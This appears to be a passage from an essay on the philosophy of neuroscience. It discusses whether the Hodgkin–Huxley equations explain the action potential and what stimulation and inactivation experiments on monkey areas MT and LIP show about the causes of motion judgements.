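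A voltage clamp breaks this loop. Hodgkin and Huxley threaded two wires along the inside of the axon. One measured the voltage, and an amplifier passed current through the other to keep the voltage at whatever value they chose. If sodium carried positive charge into the axon, the amplifier removed the same amount, so its current matched the current crossing the membrane. George Marmont, who worked with Kenneth Cole in Chicago, had invented the clamp. Cole used a single wire both to pass current and to measure voltage, which distorted the larger currents. Adding a second wire avoided this distortion.

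The clamp comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because the amplifier fixes the voltage and stops the ionic currents from changing it as they normally would. But the clamp also changes the current through the membrane, which might itself have altered the permeability. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, could rule this out because, when they lowered the sodium outside the cell far enough, the sodium current at a given voltage reversed direction but still rose and fell over the same time course. The permeability evidently depended on the voltage rather than the current.

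They separated the two main currents by replacing sodium in the sea water with choline, which does not carry the early inward current. They then divided each current by its driving force, the difference between the membrane voltage and the ion's equilibrium potential. This gave the membrane's conductance for that ion, which measures how easily the ion gets through. After a depolarisation, sodium conductance rose quickly and then fell again, even though the voltage stayed constant. Potassium conductance rose more slowly and stayed high.

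### The total current equation

Hodgkin and Huxley put these findings into one equation for the current through a square centimetre of membrane:

*I* = *C*ₘ d*V*/d*t* + *ḡ*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) + *ḡ*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *ḡ*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ).

The four terms on the right are currents that add up to the total. The first charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. Potassium ions carry the second, sodium ions carry the third, and chloride and other ions carry the fourth, a small "leakage" current.

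| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | total current through the membrane | measurement |
| *V* | voltage, counted from its resting value | measurement, or the experimenter's choice under the clamp |
| *C*ₘ | membrane capacity: charge stored per unit of voltage | measurement |
| *V*ₖ, *V*ₙₐ, *V*ₗ | equilibrium potentials for potassium, sodium and leakage, also counted from rest | measurement |
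| *ḡ*ₖ, *ḡ*ₙₐ | greatest possible conductance for potassium and sodium | extrapolation from measured conductances |
| *ḡ*ₗ | leakage conductance, a constant | measurement, though not a precise one |
| *n* | how far the potassium conductance has switched on, from 0 to 1 | curve fitting |
| *m* | how far the sodium conductance has switched on, from 0 to 1 | curve fitting |
| *h* | how far the sodium conductance is still available, from 0 to 1 | curve fitting |
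| the powers 4 and 3 | how steeply conductance depends on *n* and *m* | curve fitting |

The conductances at each moment came from measured currents and voltages, whereas *n*, *m* and *h* are quantities that Hodgkin and Huxley introduced to describe how those conductances change. Each obeys an equation of the same form. For potassium it is

d*n*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *n*) − *βn*,

where *α* and *β* are rates that depend only on the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, *n* settles at *α*/(*α* + *β*). In one axon, with the voltage 100 mV above rest, *α* was 0.866 and *β* was 0.043 per millisecond, so *n* settled at 0.953. At rest it was 0.315.

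Raising *n* to the fourth power turns a moderate change in *n* into a very large change in conductance. If *n* triples from 0.3 to 0.9, *n*⁴ rises 81-fold, from 0.008 to 0.66. The potassium conductance of that axon rose about 83-fold, from 0.24 to 20 units.

The fourth power also reproduced the timing of the potassium conductance, which rises after a delay when the axon is depolarised but starts falling at once when the voltage returns to rest. A variable *n* that approaches its final value exponentially changes without delay in both directions, but raising it to the fourth power delays the rise. If *n* starts at 0 and rises towards 1, then after a tenth of its time constant it has reached 0.095, and *n*⁴ is still below 0.0001. When *n* falls from 1 towards 0, *n*⁴ loses a third of its value in the same interval.

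Hodgkin and Huxley were open about how many of these choices they made for convenience. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay better, but they did not think the improvement worth the complication. They could have described sodium conductance with one variable in a more complicated equation, but chose two variables because these were easier to apply. They set *ḡ*ₖ about 20 per cent above the largest conductance they had recorded at 100 mV, an assumption they called "somewhat arbitrary".

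Hodgkin and Huxley did suggest a physical picture, in which potassium can cross the membrane only where four similar charged particles have all moved into a certain position. If each particle is in position with probability *n*, independently of the others, all four are there with probability *n*⁴. Sodium would need three activating particles in position and no blocking particle, which gives *m*³*h*.

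Hodgkin and Huxley then tested the equations on phenomena they had not used to fit them. To calculate a travelling impulse, they guessed its speed and worked through the equations in small steps. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage diverged towards plus or minus infinity, and they tried another speed. At the right speed, the voltage returned to rest. For one axon this gave 18.8 metres per second, against a measured 21.2. The equations also gave roughly the right threshold for firing and the right refractory period, the interval after an impulse when the axon cannot fire or fires only weakly. However, the calculated peaks were too sharp, because potassium conductance rose too early. The calculated exchange of potassium during an impulse was also too large, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

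### Two verdicts

Hodgkin and Huxley assessed their success in two consecutive paragraphs, and philosophers have quoted one or the other ever since. In the first, they warned that the agreement with experiment was no evidence that the equations were more than "an empirical description" of how the permeabilities change over time. Equations "of very different form" would probably have predicted the axon's behaviour equally well. In the second, they said that fairly simple changes in permeability in response to voltage were "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena the equations had reproduced.

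These statements are consistent because the warning concerns why the permeabilities change as they do, whereas the claim of success concerns what follows once they have changed.

### Sketches, possible mechanisms and filler terms

Craver relies on the warning to argue that the equations for *n*, *m* and *h* are phenomenological, meaning that they describe how conductance changes with voltage and time but not what changes it. He compares them to the epicycles in Ptolemy's astronomy, circles upon circles that predicted the planets' apparent positions well but corresponded to nothing that moves the planets. Craver also quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk's remark that a lookup table of conductances would have done the same job.

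The model is a particularly hard case for the old view that explaining an event means deducing it from laws. It includes laws of physics and chemistry from which one can derive features of the impulse, given the conditions. Craver, in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, therefore calls it "an apparent dream case" for that view, but argues that the derivation still isn't enough to explain the impulse.

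Craver places models on a scale according to how much of a mechanism they describe. Phenomenological models, at one end, describe none of it. A mechanism sketch describes some of the parts and activities but leaves gaps. An ideally complete description, at the other end, includes every part, activity and feature of organisation that is relevant to the phenomenon. No one would want to use it, because it would contain too much for a person to follow. Most useful models lie in between and leave out whatever does not matter for their purpose.

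How detailed a model is and whether it is true are separate questions, since a how-possibly model can be very detailed and still describe parts that do not exist. Craver places "how-plausibly" models, which fit what researchers already know about the parts, between how-possibly and how-actually ones. For parts to count as real, Craver wants researchers to detect them by several independent methods and use them to change other things in the cell. The parts must also exist under the conditions in question and make a difference to the phenomenon.

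Gaps are much harder to see when a word covers them than when a diagram marks them with a question mark. Craver calls words such as "encode", "process", "represent" and "inhibit" filler terms when they name an activity without specifying what it is. If someone reports that cells in V4 encode colour, for instance, we still don't know what those cells, or later ones, do with the signals they receive. Filler terms are harmless when researchers acknowledge them as placeholders or can replace them with a known process, as they can with "coding" in DNA, but they do damage when people forget that something remains to be found out.

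"Channel" was once a term of this kind. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that Hodgkin and Huxley never mentioned ion channels in their 1952 papers. In the late 1960s the physiologists Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong argued that ions pass through protein pores with gates. Hille recalled that prominent scientists at the annual Biophysical Society meetings would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it implied nothing about mechanism.

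On Craver's account, then, the gating equations in the 1952 work were phenomenological, and the moving particles were a how-possibly model. Hodgkin and Huxley's knowledge of ions, membranes and currents was a sketch, and so a partial explanation. Craver thinks researchers had a full explanation only once they discovered how channels work.

### Leaving the molecules out on purpose

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies by distinguishing sketches, which lack details that would improve the explanation, from abstractions, which leave out details the explanation does not need. Levy thinks the 1952 model is an abstraction whose purpose was to show how the electrical behaviour of a whole axon arises from a great many molecular events.

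This requires only a few assumptions about the molecules, and Levy calls these assumptions the "discrete gating picture". In this picture, the membrane contains many separate gates, each open or closed to a particular ion. Each gate opens or closes at random, independently of the others, with a probability that depends on the voltage. The conductance of the whole membrane is then the sum of the conductances of the open gates, and *n*⁴ is the fraction of potassium gates that are open.

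Random gates can produce smooth and predictable currents because there are so many of them. If each of 1,000 gates is open with probability 0.66, about 660 will be open at any moment, and the number will typically vary by about 15, or 2 per cent. With a million gates, the variation falls below 0.1 per cent. This smoothing doesn't depend on whether the gates have four parts or six, or on how they move.

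Levy cites evidence for this picture that Hodgkin and Huxley already had. They had first hypothesised instead that a negatively charged carrier molecule ferries each sodium ion across the membrane. Depolarisation would then move the carriers first, producing a large outward current before any sodium came in. They found no such current and gave up the hypothesis. They also found that temperature strongly affects how fast sodium conductance rises but has much less effect on its maximum, as one would expect if warming makes gates move faster without adding more.

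Still, Levy concedes that Hodgkin and Huxley never set out the discrete gating picture. Most of the confirmation came later, from the patch clamp, a technique for recording the current through a single channel. In 1980 Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher published recordings from single sodium channels, which switched abruptly and at random between open and closed. When they added up several hundred of these recordings, the total resembled the smooth current of a whole cell. Nobody needed to know the structure of a channel to confirm the gating picture, which is good evidence for Levy's claim that the structure was not the missing piece. But in 1952, before these recordings, the discrete gates were closer to a how-plausibly model than to an established fact.

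Levy's account of the model's purpose is harder to accept as history. Hodgkin later recalled that he and Huxley had looked for the molecular mechanism, realised that electrical data alone would not reveal it, and "settled for the more pedestrian aim" of finding a simple set of equations. Levy answers that the model's value does not depend on what its makers first wanted. Researchers have since extended the same form of equation to many kinds of neuron by adding terms. In 1971, for example, John Connor and Charles Stevens added a second potassium current to describe neurons from gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs.

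Singam and Saraswat side with Craver in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?* (posted December 2025). They argue that abstract features of the kind Levy describes are useful for purposes like simulation but give no control over actual impulses, and that electrophysiologists wanted molecular details because those would give such control. We can check whether the model gives control by working out what it implies when an experimenter changes the axon.

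### Changing the sodium and blocking the channels

Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, proposes much the same test. Craver had objected that an equation does not specify which of its variables are causes, since it can be rearranged to put a different variable on the left. Pence accepts this about equations in general but thinks that Hodgkin and Huxley's experiments, and the causal language in their paper, leave no doubt about which variables are causes in theirs. The voltage clamp supports this because the conductance changes when an experimenter sets the voltage, so the equation for *n* describes how the conductance responds to an intervention on the voltage.

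Lowering the sodium concentration outside the axon lowers *V*ₙₐ and leaves the other equilibrium potentials unchanged. The equation then predicts a smaller driving force, a slower rise and a lower peak, and a reversed sodium current if *V*ₙₐ falls below the clamped voltage. All of this happens in real axons. But these predictions come from the driving force, *V* − *V*ₙₐ, and would be much the same if Hodgkin and Huxley had replaced *m*³*h* with another expression that fitted equally well. Experiments with sodium therefore support a causal reading of the currents but do little to test the gating variables.

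Blocking the channels has similar results. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, stops sodium from passing through its channels. To represent this in the equation, one sets *ḡ*ₙₐ to zero, which removes the inward sodium current and leaves the potassium term intact. A simulated shock to the axon then produces no impulse, as in real neurons treated with the poison. If the poison blocked only half the channels, one could halve *ḡ*ₙₐ and calculate the result. A formula that only traced the height of an impulse over time would have no such term to change. This is control over real impulses, so Singam and Saraswat's claim seems too strong.

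However, someone who knew only the equation could not have predicted this effect of tetrodotoxin without first learning that the poison blocks sodium channels. A chemist designing a similar drug would also need to know the channel's shape, which the equation leaves out. Craver argues that a full explanation must cover inhibiting conditions like these, but the 1952 model covers only their consequences for the axon.

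Pence's best case concerns the fitted variable *h*. Because *m* and *h* are separate in the equation, it should be possible to stop the sodium conductance from switching off without preventing it from switching on. In 1973 Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas did this by perfusing the inside of squid axons with pronase, a preparation of protein-digesting enzymes. The sodium conductance still rose but no longer declined. They concluded, however, that inactivation was "not entirely consistent" with the equations, in which *h* responds to the voltage directly. Later work showed that the inactivating part of the channel does not have the voltage dependence that the equations imply. Pence takes even this failure as evidence that the equations made claims about causes, since otherwise they could not have been wrong about them.

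Pence also distinguishes two things that people call "curve fitting". In the first, a researcher draws a convenient line through some data with no idea of what produced them. In the second, the researcher already has a causal hypothesis and uses the data to estimate the numbers in it, which is what Pence thinks Hodgkin and Huxley did. A causal explanation can still be right when a number in it is slightly off, just as a ball still explains a broken window if it was going at 35 miles an hour and someone says it was going at 30.

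This works well for rates and conductances, but less well for the powers. A gate with four moving parts differs in structure from one with six, and Hodgkin and Huxley chose between such numbers partly for ease of calculation. Pence takes their warning to mean only that there was not yet enough evidence to choose between two ways of writing the gating equations. But Hodgkin and Huxley said that equations of "very different form" would do, which seems a broader admission.

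### What the channels turned out to be

Later research on channels confirmed some of Hodgkin and Huxley's physical picture. Sodium and potassium have separate channels, and the potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens, in line with the four particles behind *n*⁴. Hodgkin and Huxley also estimated how much charge moves when a gate opens. Near the resting voltage, when few gates are open, a single charge per gate would make conductance grow by a factor of about 2.7 for every 25 mV of depolarisation. Sodium conductance could grow that much in only 4 mV, so they inferred about six charges. Levy reports that this estimate proved accurate. They looked for the small current that these moving charges should produce but could not detect it. Researchers have since measured it, and Craver notes that any acceptable model of the channel now has to account for it.

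The main correction is that the particles do not cross from one side of the membrane to the other. The channel is a water-filled pore in a protein that twists open when the voltage changes. A part of the protein on a flexible chain stops the sodium current by swinging into the mouth of the pore and plugging it. The sodium channel has four similar parts that respond to voltage, not the three suggested by *m*³.

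Craver calls matches like the one between the fourth power in Hodgkin and Huxley's equation and the four subunits of the potassium channel "merely fortuitous". That seems right about the number. Hodgkin and Huxley knew that a fifth or sixth power might fit better, and if they had cared more about the fit, the same reasoning would have led them to expect five or six subunits. But it is less fair to their broader idea that several charged parts must all move before an ion can pass. The delayed rise of the conductance and its steep dependence on voltage gave them reasons for that idea, and it turned out to be largely true.

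The 1952 model therefore explained how changes in sodium and potassium permeability produce an impulse with the shape, speed and threshold that physiologists observe. This explanation is mechanistic because the model's currents and conductances belong to the real membrane and respond to interventions largely as the equations imply. The model did not explain how a change in voltage alters the permeability, which its gating equations only described. Similarly, in Siegel and Craver's balloon example, the ideal gas law helps explain why the warmed balloon pops but not why gases expand.

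Pence reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing a "thin" action potential, the voltage spike that physiologists had studied since the nineteenth century, from a "thick" one that includes everything the molecules do. Even the thin version omits the mechanical, thermal and optical changes that Drukarch and Wilhelmus (2025) discuss in *Understanding the Scope of the Contemporary Controversy about the Physical Nature*. These changes travel along the axon with the spike, and Hodgkin and Huxley's theory doesn't cover them.

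The thick version may have no natural stopping point. Pence observes that "conformational change", the term researchers now use for how a sodium channel opens, plays much the same role as "inactivation" did in 1952. If an explanation could not use such terms at any level, nobody would yet have explained the action potential.

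## Judging motion: from correlated activity to cause

Hodgkin and Huxley could set the voltage of a squid axon and watch what followed. Nobody has that kind of control over the cortex of an animal making a decision. An experimenter can stimulate or silence a small patch of cortex, but the patch contains thousands of neurons with connections to many other areas. Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, and have learned a good deal from this task about what such experiments can prove.

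### The moving-dots task

In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) trained five rhesus monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. The monkey looks at a central point while dots flicker in a circular window off to one side. Each dot lasts briefly before another replaces it. The experimenters set the percentage of replacements that appear a fixed step away in one direction, and the rest appear in random places. At 100 per cent all the dots drift together, and at 0 per cent there is no overall motion. After a second or two the dots vanish, and the monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two lights, receiving a drink if it is correct.

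The capacity is therefore a relation between the dots on the screen and the light the monkey chooses. Newsome and colleagues measured it by the threshold, the percentage of dots that must move together for the monkey to be right 82 per cent of the time. In one session the threshold was 6.1 per cent.

Two areas of the cortex matter most in this case. The middle temporal area (MT) is a visual area beyond V1. More than 90 per cent of its neurons respond more strongly to one direction of motion than to the opposite one. Each MT neuron responds only to motion in one part of the visual field, its receptive field, and neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to similar directions. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain. Many of its neurons fire when the monkey intends to look at a particular place.

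During the task, an LIP neuron with one of the two targets in its receptive field fires faster as evidence for that target builds up, and slower as evidence builds up for the other. Stronger motion makes the firing change more quickly. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, note that just before the monkey moves its eyes to that target, the firing reaches about the same level however strong the motion was. This suggests that MT signals the motion from moment to moment and LIP adds up these signals until the total is high enough for a decision.

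### How well a neuron predicts the choice

Newsome and colleagues asked how well an observer could judge the direction of motion from a single MT neuron. They imagined a device that compares the neuron's response with that of an "antineuron", identical except that it prefers the opposite direction, and chooses the preferred direction of whichever responds more. Of the 60 neurons whose thresholds they calculated this way, 76 per cent had a threshold within a factor of two of the monkey's. In the session where the monkey's threshold was 6.1 per cent, the neuron's was 4.4 per cent, so the device would have slightly outperformed the animal.

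That shows MT neurons carry enough information for the task, but not that the monkey uses it. Choice probability is a more direct measure, which Kenneth Britten and colleagues applied to MT in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (1996). It is calculated from trials with the same stimulus, so any difference in the neuron's firing must come from something other than the dots. Suppose a neuron that prefers rightward motion fires 12, 15 and 18 times on three trials when the monkey chooses right, and 10, 13 and 16 times on three trials when it chooses left. The "right" trial has the higher count in six of the nine possible pairs of a "right" and a "left" trial, so the choice probability is 6/9, or about 0.67. It would be 0.5 if the neuron's firing were unrelated to the choice, and 1 if the firing predicted the choice perfectly.

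Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) measured MT and LIP in the same task and found a mean choice probability of 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*).

This doesn't show that LIP matters more to the judgement. The muscles that turn the eye would score close to 1, and nobody thinks they judge motion. A neuron with no influence on the choice could also score above 0.5 if its random fluctuations rise and fall with those of neurons that do have an influence. The choice could also influence the neuron. According to *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented*, choice probabilities may come from signals that travel back from later areas to earlier ones. The falling barometer raised the same problem, and here too the remedy is to intervene, by changing the firing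 and seeing whether the choice changes.

### Stimulating and silencing MT

Daniel Salzman, Britten and William Newsome did this in 1990 by passing a current of 10 millionths of an amp through an electrode in MT. Because neighbouring MT neurons prefer similar directions, this small current excited mostly neurons with one preferred direction. The experimenters placed the dots in those neurons' receptive field and switched the current on during a random half of the trials.

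They tested 62 sites in three monkeys, and the current significantly changed the choices at 30 of them. At 29 of the 30, the monkey chose the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often. Newsome and colleagues express the size of the effect as the extra percentage of dots that would have had to move in the preferred direction to shift the choices equally. In two experiments this was 7.7 and 20.1 per cent, both larger than the monkey's threshold in the session described above.

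Several checks make it unlikely that the current simply pushed the eyes towards one light. The preferred direction and the matching eye movement varied from site to site. In one experiment, two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them biased the choices in opposite directions. When the dots were outside the receptive field of the stimulated neurons, the effect mostly or entirely disappeared.

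Damage to MT also impaired motion judgements, as expected. Injections of a toxin that killed two or three square millimetres of MT raised the motion threshold to between three and eight times its earlier value. The threshold rose only for dots on the side of the visual field opposite the injection, because each hemisphere's MT handles the opposite side. The same monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes as well as before, so the damage had not just made it inattentive or generally worse at seeing.

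With daily practice, the monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, had a permanent deficit, though it was smaller than in the first week. Some of that recovery must have depended on areas outside MT.

Katz and colleagues used muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for a few hours by mimicking one of the brain's inhibitory chemicals. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the motion fell by 68.5 per cent. When they moved the dots to an unaffected part of the visual field, the monkeys' performance recovered.

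MT firing therefore influences the judgement, but its correlation with choice may not come entirely from that influence. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, tested this by recording local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of many cells near an electrode. Part of this signal reflects input from elsewhere, so that part persists when muscimol stops the local neurons from firing. They studied MT in two monkeys that judged motion and V4 in two others that judged shapes.

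Before the injections, fast fluctuations (70–150 cycles per second) had a choice probability of 0.521, and slower ones (30–70) had one of 0.526. When the injections silenced the local neurons, the fast signal fell to chance (0.501), but the slower one stayed at 0.521. Silent neurons cannot affect the choice, so the remaining correlation must have come from elsewhere.

The loss of the fast signal is consistent with a causal role, as Hou and colleagues say, but it is fairly weak evidence for one, because fast fluctuations closely follow local firing and would vanish with it whether or not that firing affected the choice. The monkeys' worse performance is stronger evidence.

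### Stimulating and silencing LIP

Hanks and colleagues stimulated 24 sites in LIP while two monkeys did a version of the task in which they could answer at any time. The current made the monkeys choose the target in the stimulated neurons' receptive field slightly more often, an effect equivalent to 2.1 per cent extra moving dots in one monkey and 1.0 per cent in the other. It also sped up choices of that target and slowed choices of the other one. It never triggered an eye movement by itself, and it did not change how quickly the monkeys looked at a single target when there was no decision to make.

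Hanks and colleagues compared this pattern with results from MT in terms of a "diffusion-to-bound" model. In the model, a running total *x* starts at zero and changes over time according to

d*x* = *kC* d*t* + noise,

where *C* is the strength of the motion and *k* is a constant. The decision ends when *x* reaches an upper bound for one choice or a lower bound for the other. Stimulation could make *x* climb faster, as extra moving dots would, or it could shift *x* by a fixed amount and so give one choice a head start.

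For one monkey with data from both areas, the best fit for MT was a faster climb, equivalent to 9.3 per cent extra dots, with no head start. The best fit for LIP was a head start of 16.9 per cent of the distance to the bound, with almost no change in the climb. If there is no overall motion and the bounds are equally far away before the head start, a head start of that size raises the chance of reaching the favoured bound from 50 to about 58 per cent. These results fit the idea that MT supplies the evidence and LIP holds the total. But this is a how-possibly model, since a good fit to choices and reaction times does not show that LIP neurons add up the evidence.

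Silencing LIP had a very different effect. Katz and colleagues injected muscimol where they had found neurons with the classic gradual rise in firing, and used an array of electrodes to check that the neurons had gone quiet. Over 21 sessions, sensitivity to motion fell by only 3.7 per cent, a drop that could easily have been due to chance, and the monkeys did not come to favour either target.

The drug did affect behaviour in a separate task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the one on the affected side about 9 per cent less often, and their eye movements to that side became less accurate. In the motion task, Katz and colleagues also put both targets on the affected side, in case the other hemisphere's LIP had been compensating for the silenced one, and again found no clear effect. They concluded that the decision signals in LIP do not appear to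 be critical for the judgement, and might be feedback from elsewhere or a product of long training.

They did mention that nobody had tried inactivation with the moving dots, rather than a target, in the affected part of the visual field. Yang Zhou and David Freedman tried this in 2019, with monkeys that reported the direction of motion by looking at a green or a red spot. UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* reports that the monkeys' decisions got worse while LIP was silenced and returned to normal when the drug wore off. The impairment was greater when the dots were in the affected part of the visual field than when the targets were. Zhou and Freedman concluded that LIP contributes more to interpreting what the monkey sees than to planning where it will look.

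Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) explained the null result differently in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They silenced about one and a half times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues had, and tracked the effect trial by trial. Two of their monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of a pair of targets had appeared first. In the first hundred trials after the first inactivation, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial effect, the monkeys were right about 60 per cent of the time when the correct target was on the affected side, and 80 to 100 per cent of the time when it was on the other.

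In most sessions the bias had almost gone after 500 trials, although recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. An average over a long session, or over many sessions, could therefore miss it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Katz and colleagues had looked for such fading and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough of LIP working for the monkeys to adjust even faster. They also think the earlier study's conspicuous moving elements may have discouraged monkeys from adding up evidence over time.

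Jeurissen and colleagues' own result does not show that LIP adds up evidence either. They found a consistent bias against one side, but no consistent loss of sensitivity to motion. They point out that a bias is expected when the LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence for both choices. However, a monkey that had become less interested in targets on one side would behave in much the same way.

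Recent work suggests that the role of parietal cortex depends on the task. *Time-adaptive modulation of evidence evaluation in rat posterior parietal cortex* (September 2025) notes that several experiments with null results had fixed when the animal answered. In its own task, rats responded whenever they detected a change, and silencing the parietal cortex roughly halved the odds of a correct detection. Silencing also reduced false alarms, so the rats may have become more reluctant to respond, whether or not they also became worse at detecting the change.

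*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (September 2026) separates the end of a decision from its content. Two monkeys watching moving dots first looked at a blue target to show that they had decided, and later at one of two red targets to show what they had decided. Recordings from 3,566 LIP neurons revealed distinct but coordinated signals for the two reports. Experimenters therefore have a more precise set of signals to interfere with, but the recordings do not show which of them the monkey needs.

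### Compensation and off-target effects

A brain with two routes to the same result can lose either one and still perform normally. Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, found signs of this in rats that judged streams of sounds. Silencing the parietal cortex alone did little, but it caused a strong bias when the researchers had also silenced a frontal area. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, describes a similar case in the control of eye movements. Monkeys recover from losing either the frontal eye field (in the cortex) or the superior colliculus (in the midbrain), but the deficit persists if they lose both.

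Brain imaging may have shown other areas compensating. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reports that Melanie Wilke and colleagues silenced LIP on one side and scanned monkeys that were free to choose between two targets. When the monkeys did choose the target on the affected side, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres became more active. Compensation can be even faster, as in an experiment cited by Jeurissen and colleagues that used light to suppress MT neurons and found that monkeys adjusted within a single trial.

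A positive result can also mislead, because silencing one area may disrupt another that could otherwise function without it. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats that have learned to do this still can after losing the motor cortex. Yet when the researchers silenced a small part of the motor cortex with muscimol, the rats did very badly. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex in one of these rats, and ten days later, without any practice in between, it pressed the lever as well as ever.

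Otchy and colleagues traced the cause in zebra finches, in which a region called Nif sends signals to HVC, the region that generates the timing of the song. Birds without Nif sing normally when they resume singing two days after the operation, but birds with Nif temporarily silenced produced a shapeless babble like that of very young birds. The researchers then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped sharply and its pattern during song became abnormal, but both the activity and the song recovered over the next few days. HVC could produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing Nif's input.

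A simple reading of Woodward's test misses this problem. Silencing Nif changed the song by changing HVC. Because this effect ran through Nif, the intervention meets Woodward's conditions, and Nif activity is a cause of normal song in an intact bird. It does not follow that Nif stores the song or generates its timing. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* names the relevant distinction in its title. An instructive signal carries the information a behaviour depends on, whereas a permissive one only allows other circuits to work.

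Researchers often sum up such experiments by calling an area "necessary" for a behaviour if the animal cannot do the task without it, and "sufficient" if activity there is enough by itself. Strictly, MT is neither, because a monkey with a small lesion recovers, and activity in MT could not produce a judgement without the rest of a trained monkey. The experiments can still support weaker conclusions, depending on the pattern of results.

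| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing or damage causes a lasting deficit | The animal needs the area to do this task normally | Whether the area carries the relevant information or only keeps other areas working |
| Silencing causes a deficit that fades while the area stays silent | The area was affecting performance, but the animal can do without it | Whether another area took over the job, or a disrupted area regained its own function |
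| Silencing has no effect | The animal can do the task without the tissue that went silent | Whether the area normally contributes, and whether the drug reached enough of it |
| Stimulation shifts the choice | Activity there can influence the choice, given the rest of the brain | Whether natural activity has the same effect, and whether the current acted through other areas |

The evidence for MT is strong because results from several methods agree, and those methods are unlikely to share the same errors. Stimulation shifts choices toward the neurons' preferred direction, which would be hard to explain if MT merely enabled the judgment. Stimulation and large injections show that LIP influences choice, but the evidence that it adds up the motion signals is still mostly correlational.

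### When is a cause part of the mechanism?

Craver proposed a test for whether something is a component of a mechanism in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He called it mutual manipulability. Applied to MT and the monkey's judgement of motion, it has three conditions:

1. The MT neurons are part of the monkey.
2. Some intervention that changes their firing changes how the monkey judges motion.
3. Some intervention that gets the monkey to judge motion, or changes how it does so, changes their firing.

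The neurons' firing is a component of the mechanism if all three conditions hold, and it is not a component if neither kind of intervention would have any effect. Craver left the cases in between undecided.

The test is meant to exclude background conditions. A monkey needs a heartbeat to judge motion, but giving it dots to judge barely changes its heartbeat, and no subtle change to the heartbeat would make it see the dots move left. MT passes easily because stimulating it changes the judgement and moving dots change its firing. LIP also passes if a bias in choosing counts as a change in judging motion, because the second condition requires only that *some* intervention has an effect. A single null result therefore cannot show that LIP fails.

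Most criticism has focused on the third condition. In 2016 the philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that nobody can carry out the intervention it requires. In outline, their objection is as follows:

1. To meet Woodward's conditions, the experimenter would have to change the neurons' firing only by way of the monkey's judging.
2. The monkey's judging consists partly of what its MT neurons do. It doesn't cause their firing, just as a parade's progress down the street doesn't cause the marchers to walk.
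3. So a change in the neurons' firing cannot come *through* the judging.
4. Whatever the experimenter does to make the monkey judge must therefore act on some of its parts by another route.

Philosophers call an intervention of this kind "fat-handed" because it affects more than its target. This problem is a serious objection to Craver's original wording, since he defined the test in Woodward's terms.

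One reply, from Woodward, is to loosen the definition of an intervention so that an intervention on a whole may also change whatever the whole consists of, since no one could change the whole while keeping those parts fixed. Baumgartner and Gebharter answered that the looser test does not distinguish a component from something that shares a cause with the capacity. They preferred to treat fat-handedness as evidence about what a capacity consists of. If every way of changing a capacity also changes some of the same parts, the best explanation may be that the capacity consists of what those parts do.

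In another reply, Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich argued in 2021 that "top-down" experiments do not intervene on the whole. The experimenter changes an input, such as the dots on the screen, and records how the neurons respond. In a "bottom-up" experiment, the experimenter changes the neurons and records the effect on the output. Together, the two experiments show that the neurons lie on a causal path from input to output. For Craver and his colleagues, a relevant component is one that lies on such a path.

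This seems the better reply, because it describes what Newsome and colleagues did and doesn't require a whole to cause changes in its own parts, or the parts to cause changes in the whole. But it doesn't settle what a component contributes. Nif is also on the path to normal song, and researchers had to remove it and observe the effects to learn that it does not generate the song's timing.

### Manipulation and the study of behaviour

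By 2017, new tools had made it much easier to switch chosen neurons on and off. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, John Krakauer, Asif Ghazanfar and colleagues argued that these tools were leading researchers to neglect what animals do. An experiment may show that certain neurons cause a behaviour without explaining how the behaviour works. Drawing on Marr, they argued that researchers also need to work out what problem an animal is solving and by what procedure. Otherwise they won't know what the neurons are contributing to, however precisely they manipulate them.

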